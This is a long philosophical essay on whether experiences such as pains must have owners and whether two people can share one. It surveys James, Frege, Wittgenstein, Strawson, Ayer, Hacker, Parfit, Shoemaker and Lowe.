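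The views of two philosophers had tempted James. The German Gustav Fechner believed that the earth has a soul, to which we are related as our eyes and ears are to us. The American Josiah Royce believed in a single mind, the absolute, of which all our minds are parts. In what he calls a confession, James tells his audience that his argument about adding feelings had kept him away from such views for years. The absolute is supposed to know each of us together with everything else, but we experience ourselves "ignorantly and in division", with doubts and curiosities that a mind with every answer could not have. If a mental state is just what it appears to be, our experiences can't be literally the same as the absolute's, and a mind that knew a billion finite minds would be one more fact in addition to those billion.

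James could find only three ways out: bring back souls to do the combining, give up the logic of identity, or accept that life is irrational. He thought souls explained nothing, since saying that a soul combines our sensations is like explaining why a man has lived eighty years by calling him an octogenarian. So he gave up the logic, "fairly, squarely, and irrevocably". He had found no mistake in his old argument, but he had come to think its conclusion, a universe broken into experiences with no being in common, was intolerable. He says that he had covered hundreds of sheets with notes on the problem, and that he would not have dared to take this step without reading the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who denied that concepts could capture the flow of experience.

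It isn't clear that James had to go so far. In his own example, the estate might be everything that one heir owns and a small part of what another owns, and there is no contradiction because the two descriptions concern different heirs. Similarly, Ann might have a taste on its own while a larger mind had the same taste along with much else. James would reply that the rest of what the larger mind experiences alters the taste, just as he thought that a note sounds different depending on the notes before it. Where that happens, there are two tastes, but he gives no reason to think it must always happen.

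He also argues that two ways of witnessing something require two witnesses. This is fair, but two witnesses need not mean two experiences unless the witness *is* the experience. James had said almost exactly this in the *Principles*, where the passing thought is the only thinker that psychology needs. If there is no subject apart from the thought, a second subject has to be a second thought. Those who distinguish subjects from experiences can allow two subjects to share one experience. Roelofs (2015) uses this distinction in *Combining Minds* to argue that a composite subject could share the experiences of its parts.

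### Frege's walk in the country

Frege wanted the no-sharing claim for a different purpose. In *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), Frege (1918) examines what logic is about. He calls anything that can be true or false a thought, so his thoughts are contents. To show that thoughts aren't in anyone's mind, he compares them with "ideas", his word for sense impressions, imaginings, feelings, moods and wishes. Ann's headache is an idea in this sense.

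He imagines going for a walk with a companion, and lists four ways in which ideas differ from the things they pass:

- Nobody can see, touch, smell, taste or hear an idea. Frege sees the green field, but he does not see his impression of green. He has it.
- Ideas are things that one has, and an idea that someone has belongs to the content of his consciousness.
- Ideas need a bearer. The field is there whether or not Frege looks at it, but his impression of it exists only because of him.
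- Each idea has only one bearer.

The third difference is the ownership claim. In the translation that Márton and Tőzsér quote, Frege says it "seems absurd to us" that a pain or a wish should rove about the world without a bearer. He adds that an inner world presupposes the person whose inner world it is. This is true but doesn't help much, because it already describes the experiences as somebody's. That leaves the appeal to absurdity. Many readers will share Frege's reaction, but Hume considered a perception existing by itself and didn't find it absurd, and Frege doesn't say what was wrong with Hume's reasoning.

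Frege supports the fourth with an example. He spots a strawberry among its leaves, but his colour-blind companion misses it. Does the companion see the berry as green, the leaves as red, or both as some colour Frege has never seen? Frege thinks nobody can answer this question and that it does not even make sense, because to compare the two impressions we would have to bring them together in one consciousness. Even if an idea could vanish from one mind just as an idea appeared in another, we could never settle whether it was the same idea.

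This remark is weaker support than it looks. Our inability to tell whether one idea had moved or a new one had replaced it doesn't show that a new one had replaced it. If the question has no answer, Frege can't justify answering "no" any more than "yes". He is also mainly discussing whether two impressions are alike, not whether they are the same one. Ann and Ben might have no way to compare their tastes of lemon even if they shared a single taste.

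Frege then says that being the content of *his* consciousness is so essential to each of his ideas that another person's idea is, "just as such, distinct from mine." This doesn't prove that an idea can have only one bearer. Even if Ann's pain is essentially Ann's, it could also be essentially Ben's, as a handshake between them is essentially his and hers. To rule this out, Frege would have to say that the pain is essentially the content of Ann's consciousness *and of nobody else's*, which is what he was supposed to be proving.

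Frege also argues that if two people had the same idea, it would exist independently of each of them. His reasoning seems to be that if Ann and Ben shared a pain, it could continue in Ben after Ann had lost it, so it would not need Ann, and by the same reasoning it would not need Ben. It would then be like the field, and ideas are not like that. This argument has two gaps. A shared pain might need both of them and stop as soon as either dropped out, as a handshake does. And even if it could continue without either one, it might still need at least one of them, just as a committee can survive the loss of any one member but not the loss of all of them. So the claim that every idea needs a bearer doesn't rule out an idea with two bearers.

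So for Frege, being unshareable is part of what it means to be an idea. He can use the word that way, but if nothing counts as an idea unless it has exactly one bearer, we can't assume that headaches are ideas.

### Thoughts that need no owner

Frege uses the claim that no two people can have the same idea to argue that thoughts aren't ideas. If they were, each thought would belong to only one person. Ann would have her Pythagorean theorem and Ben would have his, and neither could contradict the other. The course notes *Frege on sense and reference* reproduce a passage in which Frege compares them to two people arguing about whether a hundred-mark note is genuine, when each means the note in his own pocket and gives "genuine" his own sense. But people do work together on one science, so thoughts can't be ideas. Frege doesn't think they are objects in space either, and puts them in a "third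 realm". Like ideas, they are invisible, but like objects in space, they exist whether or not they belong to anyone's consciousness.

In an earlier comparison, Frege describes looking at the moon through a telescope. The image inside the telescope shows the moon from only one side, but several people could look at it, while each would have his own retinal image. The telescope's image corresponds to the sense of an expression, which people can share, and the retinal image to an idea. James had made a similar distinction within one person's life. He denied that we ever have exactly the same sensation twice, because the brain has always changed in the meantime, and said that we instead get the same *object* twice, such as the same note or the same green grass.

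None of this shows that thinking can occur without a thinker. Frege says that we grasp thoughts rather than produce them, and that grasping a thought requires someone to grasp it. That person is the bearer of the *thinking*, but not of the thought.

Two of Frege's examples show that needing an owner differs from being inaccessible to other people. In one, a doctor consults a colleague about a patient's pain. The doctors have their own ideas of the pain, but they discuss the pain itself, which neither of them has. So an idea that only one person has can be a topic for others. In the other example, a man called Dr Lauben thinks that he has been wounded. Frege says that each person is presented to himself in a special way in which he is presented to nobody else, and that if Lauben thinks of himself in this way, only he can grasp the resulting thought. Frege still wouldn't count this thought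 as an idea that Lauben bears, which is awkward because he uses the fact that we can share thoughts to argue that they aren't ideas.

### My ideas and a larger mind

While arguing that each idea has only one bearer, Frege asks whether everything in his consciousness could also be in a more comprehensive, perhaps divine, consciousness. He says this would be possible only if he were himself part of the divine being, but then asks whether the ideas would really be his and whether he would be their bearer. He leaves this unresolved and sets the possibility aside because it goes so far beyond the limits of human understanding.

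James had struggled with this question in Oxford ten years earlier. Suppose that Ann is part of a divine mind and has a headache. Either one headache has two bearers, Ann and God, or God alone has it and Ann only seems to, or God has a second headache exactly like hers. Frege's questions suggest that he was worried about the second possibility. James's argument about adding feelings leads to the third. The first possibility would be a counterexample to the no-sharing claim, and Frege gives no argument against it. He concludes first that every idea has only one bearer, and then that "no two men have the same idea." The second statement could be true even if the first were false, because God is not another man and, on this supposition, Ann is not separate from God.

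## Wittgenstein, Strawson and the dispute over whether pains have owners

Frege thought it absurd that a pain could exist without a bearer. In the 1930s a few philosophers in Vienna and Cambridge questioned this. P. F. Strawson later attacked their position, which he called the no-ownership theory, in *Individuals* (1959). He ascribed it to Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers, and more tentatively to Ludwig Wittgenstein. Strawson thought the theory worth constructing whether or not anyone had explicitly held it.

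Madden reports that Wittgenstein, in Cambridge lectures known from Moore's notes, agreed with Lichtenberg that we should say "it thinks" on the model of "it rains". He had already written in his *Tractatus* that the eye is not among the things in the visual field. Moore complained that Wittgenstein did not distinguish what someone sees from her seeing of it. When Ann looks at the fruit bowl, she sees lemons and no subject, but her *seeing* of the lemons might still need a subject.

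Schlick's version relied more on the body. Ann sees nothing when one particular pair of eyes is shut, and she hurts when one particular foot hits a stone. These are causal facts that could have been different. In notes he dictated to students in the 1930s, Wittgenstein imagined a man who closes his eyes and feels a pain he would place in his left hand. When someone tells him to touch the painful spot, he reaches out with his right hand, looks, and finds he is touching his neighbour's hand.

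MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003) goes through Strawson's reconstruction of the theory in stages. Applied to Ann, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Ann's experiences all depend causally on one body, but they might have depended on another.
2. So the body "has" the experiences in a sense that allows for a different owner.
3. People mistake this for ownership by an Ego, a thing whose only job is to have experiences, and which could not have failed to have them.
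4. But "only those things whose ownership is logically transferable can be owned at all."
5. So the Ego owns nothing, and we have no reason to believe in it.

The fourth step is true of umbrellas but not of dents. A dent belongs to a car door even though no other door could have had that very dent. The theorist might reply that the door doesn't really own the dent, since "the door has a dent" just means that the door is dented. If so, "Ann has a pain" may just mean that Ann hurts, and that sentence still refers to someone who hurts.

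### "Another person can't have my pains"

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) does not repeat the advice to leave out the owner. In §253 he takes up the sentence "Another person can't have my pains", and asks which pains are mine and what would count as having the same one. With chairs, we can distinguish the one you saw yesterday from another exactly like it, because we could follow a chair from room to room or put two side by side. It isn't clear how we would make this distinction for pains. But Wittgenstein says that insofar as it makes sense to say that my pain is the same as his, we can both have the same pain.

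The obvious suggestion is that pains differ in place, since Ann's toothache is in her jaw and Ben's is in his. Wittgenstein answers in brackets that two people might feel pain in the very same place, and not just in corresponding places, if they were conjoined twins. (Whether any real twins share experiences is a separate question, which Cochrane (2020), in *A Case of Shared Consciousness*, asks about two sisters with connected brains.)

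This is a problem for anyone who holds that pains are private. If pains differ only in kind and place, then conjoined twins Ann and Ben, who feel the same kind of pain where their bodies join, share one pain, and another person *can* have my pain. If the twins have two pains, place does not distinguish them, and the only difference left is that one pain is Ann's and the other is Ben's. "Another person can't have my pains" then expresses a rule for counting pains, not something the speaker has discovered about them by looking inward.

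According to *On Siamese Twins and Philosophical Zombies*, a paper on this passage, a statement that one pain is the same as another makes sense when it reports something that could have been otherwise. It might report that two pains are of the same sort, as when we say that today's chair is the same as yesterday's, or that the place where Fred has a pain is the place where Bob has one. Neither report gives sense to the claim that Fred's pain could only have been Fred's.

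Wittgenstein recalls someone who struck himself on the breast during a discussion and insisted that surely nobody else could have *this* pain. He replies that stressing the word "this" does not define a criterion of identity. We can point at a chair and say "this one" because we already know what it takes for something to be the same chair.

### Two chairs of the same colour

In *Wittgenstein* (2019), part of a long commentary on the *Investigations*, P. M. S. Hacker defends the view that two people's experiences can be "just the same". He distinguishes this from both numerical and qualitative sameness. In the *Introduction* (2019) to a dialogue on the ownership of pain, he says that virtually all philosophers have thought the opposite, and he quotes Frege's remark, "You can't have my pain, and I can't have your sympathy." He thinks Wittgenstein was the first to challenge their view, but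 did so too briefly for most readers to follow.

Hacker compares pains with colours. If two chairs are maroon, they have the same colour, rather than two colours that are exactly alike, because the chair a colour belongs to is not one of the features that distinguish maroon from navy blue. Likewise, he argues, if Ann and Ben both have a dull, throbbing ache in the left temple, they have the same headache. That Ann has it is a fact about Ann, not a feature of the headache.

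If this is right, we can't use Leibniz's Law to prove that there are two headaches by saying that Ann's belongs to Ann and Ben's does not. Even if it's wrong, that premise assumes what it should prove, because if Ann and Ben share one headache, then Ben's headache *does* belong to Ann.

The comparison also explains why Hacker rejects both of the usual descriptions. Two chairs can match in every respect, so it is useful to distinguish "exactly alike" from "one and the same". Colours that match in every respect are one colour, and he thinks that pains are like colours in this way. The phrase "qualitatively identical but numerically distinct" would then apply to objects like chairs but not to pains.

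Some philosophers would reject even his claim about the chairs. They believe in what Madden calls quality instances. On their view, the first chair has its own maroon, which would cease to exist if that chair burned. They would therefore count two maroons in the dining room, and they would also count two headaches.

### An anaesthetic for one of them

You can see what Hacker's comparison leaves out without any such theory of colours. Suppose Ann and Ben have had exactly similar toothaches all morning. At noon a dentist numbs Ann's jaw. Ben has no injection and suffers until three. Something stopped at noon, and something else went on, so there seem to have been two pains.

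A follower of Hacker can answer that if someone paints the first chair white, the chair stops being maroon, but maroon itself does not end. Likewise, they would say, Ann stops having a pain that Ben still has. But Ann's hurting did end at noon, even if we decide not to call it a pain. It had begun at breakfast, kept her from reading and sent her to the dentist, and Ben's hurting did none of those things. These hurtings are dated occurrences, or tokens, and the no-sharing claim is about tokens.

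Ordinary talk supports Hacker to some extent. A doctor can correctly say that two patients have the same pain, because she is talking about a type of pain. Hacker's example in *The Sad and Sorry History of Consciousness* also concerns types. Smelling lilac and smelling roses may be equally pleasant, but they are different experiences because they are experiences of different things. This distinguishes kinds of experience, but it leaves open how many smellings there are when Ann and Ben both smell lilac.

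The anaesthetic example shows that two people's pains can match exactly and still be two pains. But like the argument from separate slices of lemon, it works only where the pains have separate causes. People who think that experiences are not physical may find it harder to justify counting two pains, since they cannot just point to two brains. Vacchablogga's *The identity of indiscernible experiences* (2019) argues that if dualism or idealism is true, two people who have exactly similar pains at the same time share one pain.

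One could instead treat a pain's owner as part of what makes it the same pain. Schroeder (2024), in *Can I Have Your Pain?*, reports that Anthony Kenny accepted this and considered it a trivial point of grammar. You can't have my sneeze, because if you sneeze, the sneeze is yours. You can still know all about my sneezes, so Kenny thought that a pain could belong to only one person without being secret. Schroeder objects that this is easier to say about sneezes and blushes, which are visible events in physical space in a way that pains are not.

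Kenny's grammatical point also proves less than it seems to, because it doesn't rule out a shared pain. If Ben sneezes, the sneeze is his, but it doesn't follow that it is nobody else's. If Ben sings a duet with Ann, the singing is his and also hers. To rule out a shared pain, one would have to show that hurting is more like sneezing than like singing a duet, and that depends partly on what makes an event the event it is.

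### Strawson's case against the no-ownership theory

Strawson held that pains are particular things with owners, and he thought that the no-ownership theorist could not state her theory without assuming that they have owners. He opens the third chapter of *Individuals* by asking why we ascribe states of consciousness to anything at all, and why we ascribe them to the same things that have a height and a weight.

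Strawson thought that the special role of one body in each person's experience does not explain why she should have a concept of herself, or think of the experiences as belonging to anything. He points out that this role could have been split among three bodies. Whether someone saw anything could depend on the eyelids of one body, where she saw from on the location of another, and which way she looked on the head of a third. As things are, one body does all of this for each of us, which is a good reason for a person to have a very special regard for it.

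The no-ownership theorist claims that this causal fact is all there is to ownership. Strawson's reply is that she cannot say what the fact is. Let Ann be the theorist, and call her body B. She needs a statement that is true but could have been false, because the point of her theory is that the only real ownership is the kind that could have been different. These are her options:

- **"All experiences depend on B."** This avoids the word "my", but it is false, since Ben's toothache does not depend on Ann's body.
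- **"All my experiences depend on B", where "my experiences" means "the experiences that depend on B".** This is true, but it says only that the experiences that depend on B depend on B. It could not have been false, so it is not the fact that Ann was looking for.
- **"All my experiences depend on B", where "my" picks out a group of experiences in some other way.** This is true and could have been false, as the story of the three bodies shows. But Ann has now used a kind of ownership that is different from dependence on B, and she was supposed to be showing that there is no such thing.

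Strawson concluded that the theory is "not coherent".

At least one option is missing. As MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Ann might say that all *these* experiences depend on B. She attends to an ache, a taste of lemon and the ringing of a telephone, and finds that they all depend on one body. "These" picks out some experiences and not others without mentioning an owner. One may ask who is attending to them. Madden suggests the theorist can answer that some experiences cause a further thought about them, and that this is all it takes for them, and not others, to be "these".

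Madden also observes that the theory doesn't depend on Schlick's explanation of why people believe in owners. They might believe in them because we usually refer to experiences with phrases such as "Ann's tasting", or because of how the brain represents the person whose brain it is. If Strawson's argument had worked, it would have refuted Schlick's explanation of the belief without showing that the belief was correct.

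### Do experiences owe their identity to persons?

Strawson had a more direct argument that experiences have owners. He says that when we talk to one another about a particular experience, we can pick it out only as the experience of some person we have identified. He infers that experiences owe their identity to the persons who have them, and that one person's experience could not have been anyone else's. This is the no-transfer claim, and if the argument is sound, it refutes the principle that whatever someone owns could have had a different owner.

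Even if we can refer to Ann's toothache only by mentioning Ann, that doesn't by itself show that Ben couldn't have had it. MIT OpenCourseWare uses an analogy in which we can identify places only by mentioning the objects in them. I could then tell you where a stain is only by saying that it is where the lamp stands. But the lamp could still have stood somewhere else, and a chair could have occupied that place.

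The argument also would not rule out shared pains. A pain whose identity depended on Ann might depend on Ben as well, just as a handshake's identity depends on both people.

The premise about reference is questionable too. In *Strawson's transcendental deduction*, Zemach argues that we can identify groups of experiences without referring to whoever has them. He thinks we distinguish and group mental events just as we do physical ones. We can pick out a flash of lightning by its time and place, or as the one that split the oak. Similarly, a dentist might refer to "the pain that the drill caused at ten past nine". Strawson could reply that the drill was in somebody's mouth. It was, but the dentist could notice a wince and ask what caused the pain before she knew whose mouth it was.

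### Ayer, Zemach and the 8.15 bus

A. J. Ayer had replied to Strawson in "The Concept of a Person" (1963). He was willing to accept the option Strawson called trivial, that an experience is Ann's because it depends in a certain way on Ann's body. He thought Strawson had failed to distinguish two statements. The first is that an experience of a certain kind occurs when this body is in a certain state. This could have been false, since a drill touching that nerve might have caused no pain. The second is that an experience that depends in this way on Ann's body is Ann's. This is true by definition, but the theory never required it to be an empirical claim.

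Zemach points to the same weakness when he charges Strawson with confusing necessity *de dicto* with necessity *de re*. The sentence "All the passengers on the 8.15 bus are on the 8.15 bus" cannot be false, so it is necessary *de dicto*. But Cara, one of the passengers, might have overslept and caught the 8.45, so it is not necessary *de re*, of her, that she is on the 8.15. The necessity of the sentence does not imply that any passenger had to take that bus.

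Experiences are like the passengers, and body B is like the bus. Strawson is right that if "my experiences" means "the experiences that depend on B", then "All my experiences depend on B" cannot be false. But one of those experiences, Ann's toothache, might have depended on some other body, just as Cara might have caught some other bus. So each of Ann's experiences depends on B only contingently, and the theorist can still say that its causal owner could have been different. To show that the theory is trivial, Strawson would have to show that no experience could have depended on a different body, and his own story about the three bodies suggests that he did not believe that.

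Strawson can fairly object that Ayer's definition leaves something out. We wanted to know why this ache, this taste and this ringing go together as one person's experiences. Ayer defines experiences as one person's if they depend on one body, so we can no longer treat it as a surprising fact that one person's experiences all depend on one body. Ayer also has to say which kind of dependence he means. If Ann punches Ben, his pain depends on the state of her fist, but it isn't her pain. Ayer must rule out such cases without describing the right kind of dependence as the way people's experiences depend on their *own* bodies.

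Zemach prefers to say that a person is made up partly of mental particulars, and that her thoughts are hers in the sense in which her legs are hers, as parts of a whole. He accepts, as many people would not, that Ann must therefore use criteria to tell which experiences are her own and can make mistakes, even about present ones. In a tangle of blankets, she might mistake someone else's leg for hers. But Madden notes that when Ann judges in the normal way that she is in pain, it doesn't seem that she could be right that someone is in pain and wrong only about who it is. I don't think this refutes the comparison with legs, since the only pains Ann can notice in that way may be those that are already parts of her.

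### What is left of Strawson's case

Strawson was right that having an experience involves more than its depending on a body, and Madden gives a good argument for this. Imagine a pain that depends on one body and a view of a garden that depends on another. Schlick thought that such a case would let us make sense of experiences with more than one owner. But one person with two bodies might have both experiences, or two people might have one each. These situations differ even though each experience depends on the same body in both, so causal ownership by a body cannot explain the difference. It also seems possible for two people's experiences to depend on a single body. Ayer's definition would give the wrong answer in at least one of these cases.

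The missing relation need not be a relation to a bearer. A no-ownership theorist can say that the pain and the view belong to one bundle if they have the right causal links to each other, and to two bundles if they do not. Or she can define an owner in terms of the relations among experiences. Madden compares this with defining the direction of a line by saying that two lines have the same direction just in case they are parallel. Similarly, two experiences would have the same owner just in case they were conscious together. Such an owner would depend on the experiences, not the other way round. So after Strawson's argument, the theorist still needs a relation that groups experiences without referring to persons, which Hume had failed to find.

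Strawson's own account of persons also survives in part. He held that the concept of a person is primitive, meaning that we do not build it from the concepts of a body and a mind. On his view, a person is a single thing that weighs ten stone and has a toothache. He argued that you can ascribe experiences to yourself only if you are prepared to ascribe them to others, which requires you to be able to identify those others. You could not do so, he argued, if they were pure Egos with no physical characteristics.

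The first of these claims is weaker than it sounds. Strawson says in a footnote that the point is purely logical, and MIT OpenCourseWare treats it as an instance of the general rule that anyone who applies a predicate to one thing should be prepared to apply it to others. Strawson also held that behaviour gives us, in some sense, logically adequate grounds for ascribing at least some mental states to other people. Ayer replied with the case of a child brought up by machines that behaved like human beings. The child would be wrong whenever he ascribed feelings to his companions, although he might still be right about his own.

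Still, it is hard to deny that we pick one another out as things that have both bodies and feelings. Snowdon, in *‘Persons’ and Persons*, doubts some of Strawson's main arguments and even the questions he starts from, but considers his description of how we think about ourselves accurate and very insightful. That description helps with the question that divided Hobbes from Descartes, because if experiences have owners of the sort we ordinarily recognise, the owners are not pure Egos. It helps less against the no-ownership theory. Strawson's project, which he called descriptive metaphysics, was to describe the actual structure of our thought about the world. A no-ownership theorist could accept the whole description and say that our thought is wrong about whether experiences have owners.

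## Parfit, Shoemaker and Lowe on describing minds without persons

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit claimed that we could describe our lives completely without saying that anybody has the experiences in them. An impersonal biography of Ann, for example, would report what happened to a certain body, every thought and taste connected with that body, and how all these things were related, but not that someone did the thinking and tasting. Parfit believed that Ann existed, but he thought that a reader could infer this from the biography.

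Parfit based the claim on his view of what people are, which he called Reductionism. On this view, Ann's existence consists in the existence of a body and a series of related mental events, and her survival from one day to the next consists in physical continuity, psychological continuity, or both. She is not a further thing, such as a soul. Saul Kripke had similarly said that a description giving all the facts about people could be complete without mentioning nations. If Ann is related to her body and experiences roughly as France is to the French, a full description of the body and the experiences should not need to mention Ann as well.

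Parfit also had to avoid circularity. A Reductionist says that two experiences belong to one person because of certain other facts. Those facts would explain nothing if we could state them only by saying that one person had both experiences. Memory is an obvious candidate for the relation that unites a person's experiences over time, but appealing to it seems circular in this way.

### Jane's memories of Venice

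John Locke explained personal identity by consciousness, which includes memory of past experiences. Joseph Butler objected that a person can remember only her own experiences, so memory presupposes the identity it is supposed to explain. *Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness* (Wiggins 1976) examined this charge of circularity at length. Sydney Shoemaker had suggested a way round it in 1970 using quasi-memory, which is like memory except that the person who quasi-remembers an experience need not be the person who had it. In Parfit's version, a person quasi-remembers an experience if she seems to remember having it, someone did have it, and her apparent memory depends causally on it in the right kind of way. Ordinary memory is the special case in which she had the experience herself.

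Parfit's example is Jane, who lets surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. (A memory trace is a lasting change, left by an experience, that makes it possible to remember the experience later.) When Jane wakes, she seems to remember looking across the water at a white church under a dark cloud. The scene is in Venice, where Paul has been and Jane has not. If she knows about the operation, she can conclude that this is how part of Paul's visit looked to him, rather than that she was there herself.

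Jane and Paul now share a type of trace and a content, namely how the church looked from across the water. No token has passed from him to her. His seeing of the church was over before the operation, and her remembering is a new token that occurs in her brain. The surgeons only copied his trace, so Paul still has it and can go on remembering Venice while Jane does. The no-transfer claim is about tokens, so the case does not contradict it.

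If the surgeons instead cut out Paul's trace and graft it into Jane, a single token has been first in Paul and then in Jane. Anyone who counts a stored memory as a mental state might say that a mental state has passed from one person to another. But a stored memory is not an episode, since Paul had it even when he was asleep. Each episode of remembering that the trace makes possible still happens in Paul or in Jane.

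Quasi-memory therefore lets a Reductionist describe psychological continuity without assuming that the same person had the earlier and later experiences. But its definition still requires that *somebody* had the earlier experience. Parfit had to remove this requirement to give a fully impersonal description, and his critics thought he could not.

### Bricks, clubs and bending branches

Shoemaker was himself a Reductionist in Parfit's sense, but he thought Parfit had moved too close to Hume's bundle theory. To him, Parfit seemed to treat experiences like bricks, which can exist without being part of a house, or like the members of a club, who could exist if there were no clubs. Shoemaker wrote that experiences "of their very nature require subjects". In his view, an experience is an experiencing, and it involves the subject as closely as the bending of a branch involves the branch.

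John McDowell made a similar objection. He doubted that we can make sense of thinking that happens as rain does, with nobody doing it, which is the comparison Lichtenberg had recommended. He also thought that Parfit had the order of explanation backwards, because we cannot use a flow of experience to explain what a person is if we need the idea of someone living a life to understand the flow.

Parfit (1999), in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, answered them both. He withdrew the claim about a complete impersonal description, though mainly in response to Quassim Cassam, who had pointed out that people have thoughts about themselves. When Ann thinks "I am late", her thought is about Ann, and a biographer who refuses to mention Ann cannot fully report it. Parfit accepted this but denied that it harms Reductionism. To report the thought "That is my audio system", we have to say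 which system the thinker has in mind, but an audio system may still be nothing more than components that work together. He also came to think that "complete" was too vague to be very useful, since what a description has to include depends on what we want it for.

Parfit agreed that all thoughts have thinkers, and said he had never meant to deny it. In 1984 he had assumed that the concept of a thinker guarantees this, so the biography did not need to mention it. By 1999 he was less sure that it does. Perhaps the concept requires more than the occurrence of one thought, and a thought could occur without whatever else is required. Or perhaps thoughts need thinkers for the deeper reason Shoemaker had tried to give. On Shoemaker's functionalist account, an event is a thought only if it plays a certain role in a larger system of mental states that depends on a persisting body, and such a system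 constitutes a thinker. If that is right, a thought without a thinker is impossible, but a Reductionist can accept this too.

### A climbing of Everest

Parfit still defended a claim about concepts, that we could think about experiences without thinking of them as having subjects. He distinguished this from the claim that there could be experiences without subjects, and he thought he needed only the conceptual claim to answer McDowell.

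To support it, he imagined beings whose lives are like ours but who have no concept of a subject. They have the concept of a body, and of a sequence of thoughts, experiences and acts connected with one body, and they name these sequences. Where we say that Tenzing climbed Everest, they say that in Tenzing there was a climbing of Everest. Instead of "I saw the fire" they say "This included a seeing of the fire", and when one of them loses his temper he says that anger has arisen here. They regard decisions as events too, which differ from other events because they result from reasoning. Parfit admitted that this is hard to believe while making a decision, but pointed out that we have no trouble thinking of last week's decisions this way.

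McDowell asked why such beings would not be "egregiously wrong" about experiences. Parfit replied that they leave out a truth but do not believe a falsehood. They are like people who have no concept of a river and think only of continuous flowings of water. These people cannot say that a river is wide or has burst its banks, but they can say that a flowing covers a wide area and has included a bursting of banks. Their country contains rivers that they never mention, and they still understand what the water is doing. Similarly, the imagined beings are subjects, though they never mention subjects. If we taught them the word "person", they would learn something new without giving up anything they already believed.

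Parfit's reply answers McDowell's worry about the order of explanation only if the beings can group experiences into sequences without relying on the idea of a subject. Parfit says that the experiences in a sequence are psychologically connected to one another and directly related to one body. This account is more promising than Hume's because Parfit can appeal to actual causal links and to brains, not just to resemblance and regular succession.

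It's less clear that the beings are thinking about *experiences*. Christopher Peacocke suggested to Parfit that it is as impossible to think of an experience without a subject as it is to think of a collision without things that collide. Parfit was inclined to disagree, but he thought that even if Peacocke was right, the beings might have a substitute for our concept of an experience. People who had only the concept of a movement of ice could not think of two glaciers colliding, since movements do not collide, but they could think of how the two movements affected each other, and so understand what happened on the mountain. This concedes much to McDowell, since he may be right about our concept even if other thinkers could manage without it.

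Parfit thought that the two ways of thinking differ in more than wording. Someone facing a brain transplant will ask whether the person who wakes up will be her. The beings can ask only whether this brain and this sequence of experiences will continue. Parfit considers this an advantage because he thinks our extra question can be empty, meaning that we might know everything that was going to happen and still find no answer to it. A believer in souls will say that the beings have missed the most important fact about the operation. The imagined scheme is therefore not independent evidence for Reductionism. Parfit used it as a test, reasoning that if his view was true, the scheme should be coherent and miss nothing of metaphysical importance.

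### Chess moves and two hospitals

Parfit answers Shoemaker's point about branches by saying that a thing can depend on a whole that it partly makes up. A chess move cannot occur outside a game, and a move in one game apparently could not have been a move in another, yet the game consists of its moves. Similarly, the trunk of a tree is essentially the trunk of that tree, even though the tree consists of its trunk and branches. In the same way, Ann's tasting might need Ann and be unable to belong to anyone else, even though Ann consists partly of such tastings. So a Reductionist can accept both the ownership claim and the no-transfer claim.

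These comparisons don't support the no-sharing claim. A battle can belong both to a campaign and to a war, and nothing in Reductionism as such prevents an experience from belonging to two sequences. Parfit mentions that if surgeons divided someone's brain and both halves survived in new bodies, some philosophers would say that two people had existed all along and had shared every experience before the operation. Parfit thought there were objections to this and to every other description of the case in terms of persons.

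He also gave an argument against the no-transfer claim. With Ann as the patient, it runs:

1. Surgeons divide Ann's brain and send the halves to two hospitals. Hospital A transplants its half into a new body, and somebody wakes up there.
2. If Hospital B destroys its half, the person who wakes up in A is Ann.
3. If Hospital B transplants its half too, two people wake up. They cannot both be Ann, and neither has a better claim than the other, so both are new people.
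4. The hospitals are not in contact, so what happens in A is intrinsically the same in either case. The person who wakes up there has the very same experiences.
5. So those experiences could have been Ann's or somebody else's.

Steps 2 and 3 rely on theories on which a person goes where her brain or psychology goes. Cleeveley (2024) names Shoemaker and Parfit as defenders of theories of this general kind. Someone who accepts both such a theory and the no-transfer claim has to reject step 4 and say that which experience is now occurring in A depends on what a surgeon is doing across town. Parfit finds that hard to believe. Steps 2 and 3 imply that who is in the bed also depends on the surgeon across town, which is hard to believe too.

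Parfit treats the questions differently because he thinks that a person's life is like a mountain range and an experience is like a mountain. Whether two mountains belong to one range depends on how other mountains connect them, but other mountains do not determine which mountain each one is. This is a fair reply for someone who is already a Reductionist. A believer in simple souls can say that different souls would wake up in A, so what happens there would not be the same. The argument shows that the no-transfer claim is hard to reconcile with some popular theories of personal identity, and leaves us to choose between the claim and those theories.

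Parfit suggests a compromise: we can count experiences in either of two ways, just as we can count victories by horses or by owners. If you had bought the Queen's horse just before it won the Derby, the same horse would have run the same race, but the victory would have been yours. He also has a good reply to those who compare experiences with dents. A dent in the roof of a truck could not have been in a different piece of metal, but the manufacturer might have put that piece of metal, already dented, into a different truck. An experience might likewise be tied to a particular group of brain cells that could have been part of someone else.

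### Lowe's circularity argument

E. J. Lowe, who thought that persons are substances in their own right, argued that psychological theories of persons are circular. *Real Selves*, one of his papers on the subject, opens by asking whether persons are substances or modes. By a mode he means something like an event, a process or a state. Senor (2003), in *E. J. Lowe, Subjects of Experience*, a review of the book in which Lowe developed his position, summarises his case against the view that mental events, processes and states wholly constitute a person. Spelled out, it goes like this:

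1. Suppose that a person consists of mental states related in certain ways.
2. Then what makes her the person she is must be which mental states they are and how they are related.
3. But what makes a token mental state the one it is includes whose state it is. Ann's seeing of her computer screen is that very seeing partly because it is Ann's.
4. So to say which states make up Ann, we must already have settled which person Ann is.
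5. So the theory takes for granted what it was supposed to explain.

Quasi-memory doesn't avoid Lowe's circle. It removes the assumption that the person who remembers an experience also had it, but the circle comes from the mental states themselves, so it would arise whatever the relation between them.

The no-transfer claim is not enough to support the third step. Even if Ann's seeing of the screen could not have been anyone else's, it doesn't follow that it is the experience it is *because* it is Ann's. Similarly, an oak's trunk could not have been another oak's, but the trunk may not owe its identity to the oak. The oak might instead owe its identity to the trunk. Parfit makes this point against Strawson, who had also moved between saying that an experience could not have had a different owner and that it owes its identity to its owner.

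A similar circle threatens functionalism. Part of what makes a state a desire to stay dry is that, together with a belief that it is raining, it tends to make someone take an umbrella. But the belief and the desire must belong to the same person. If Ann wants to stay dry and only Ben believes that it is raining, these two states won't lead either of them to take an umbrella. So if we define mental states by their roles in a person, and then define a person as a collection of states with those roles, our definitions seem circular. Shoemaker faces this objection because he combines functionalism with a psychological theory of persons.

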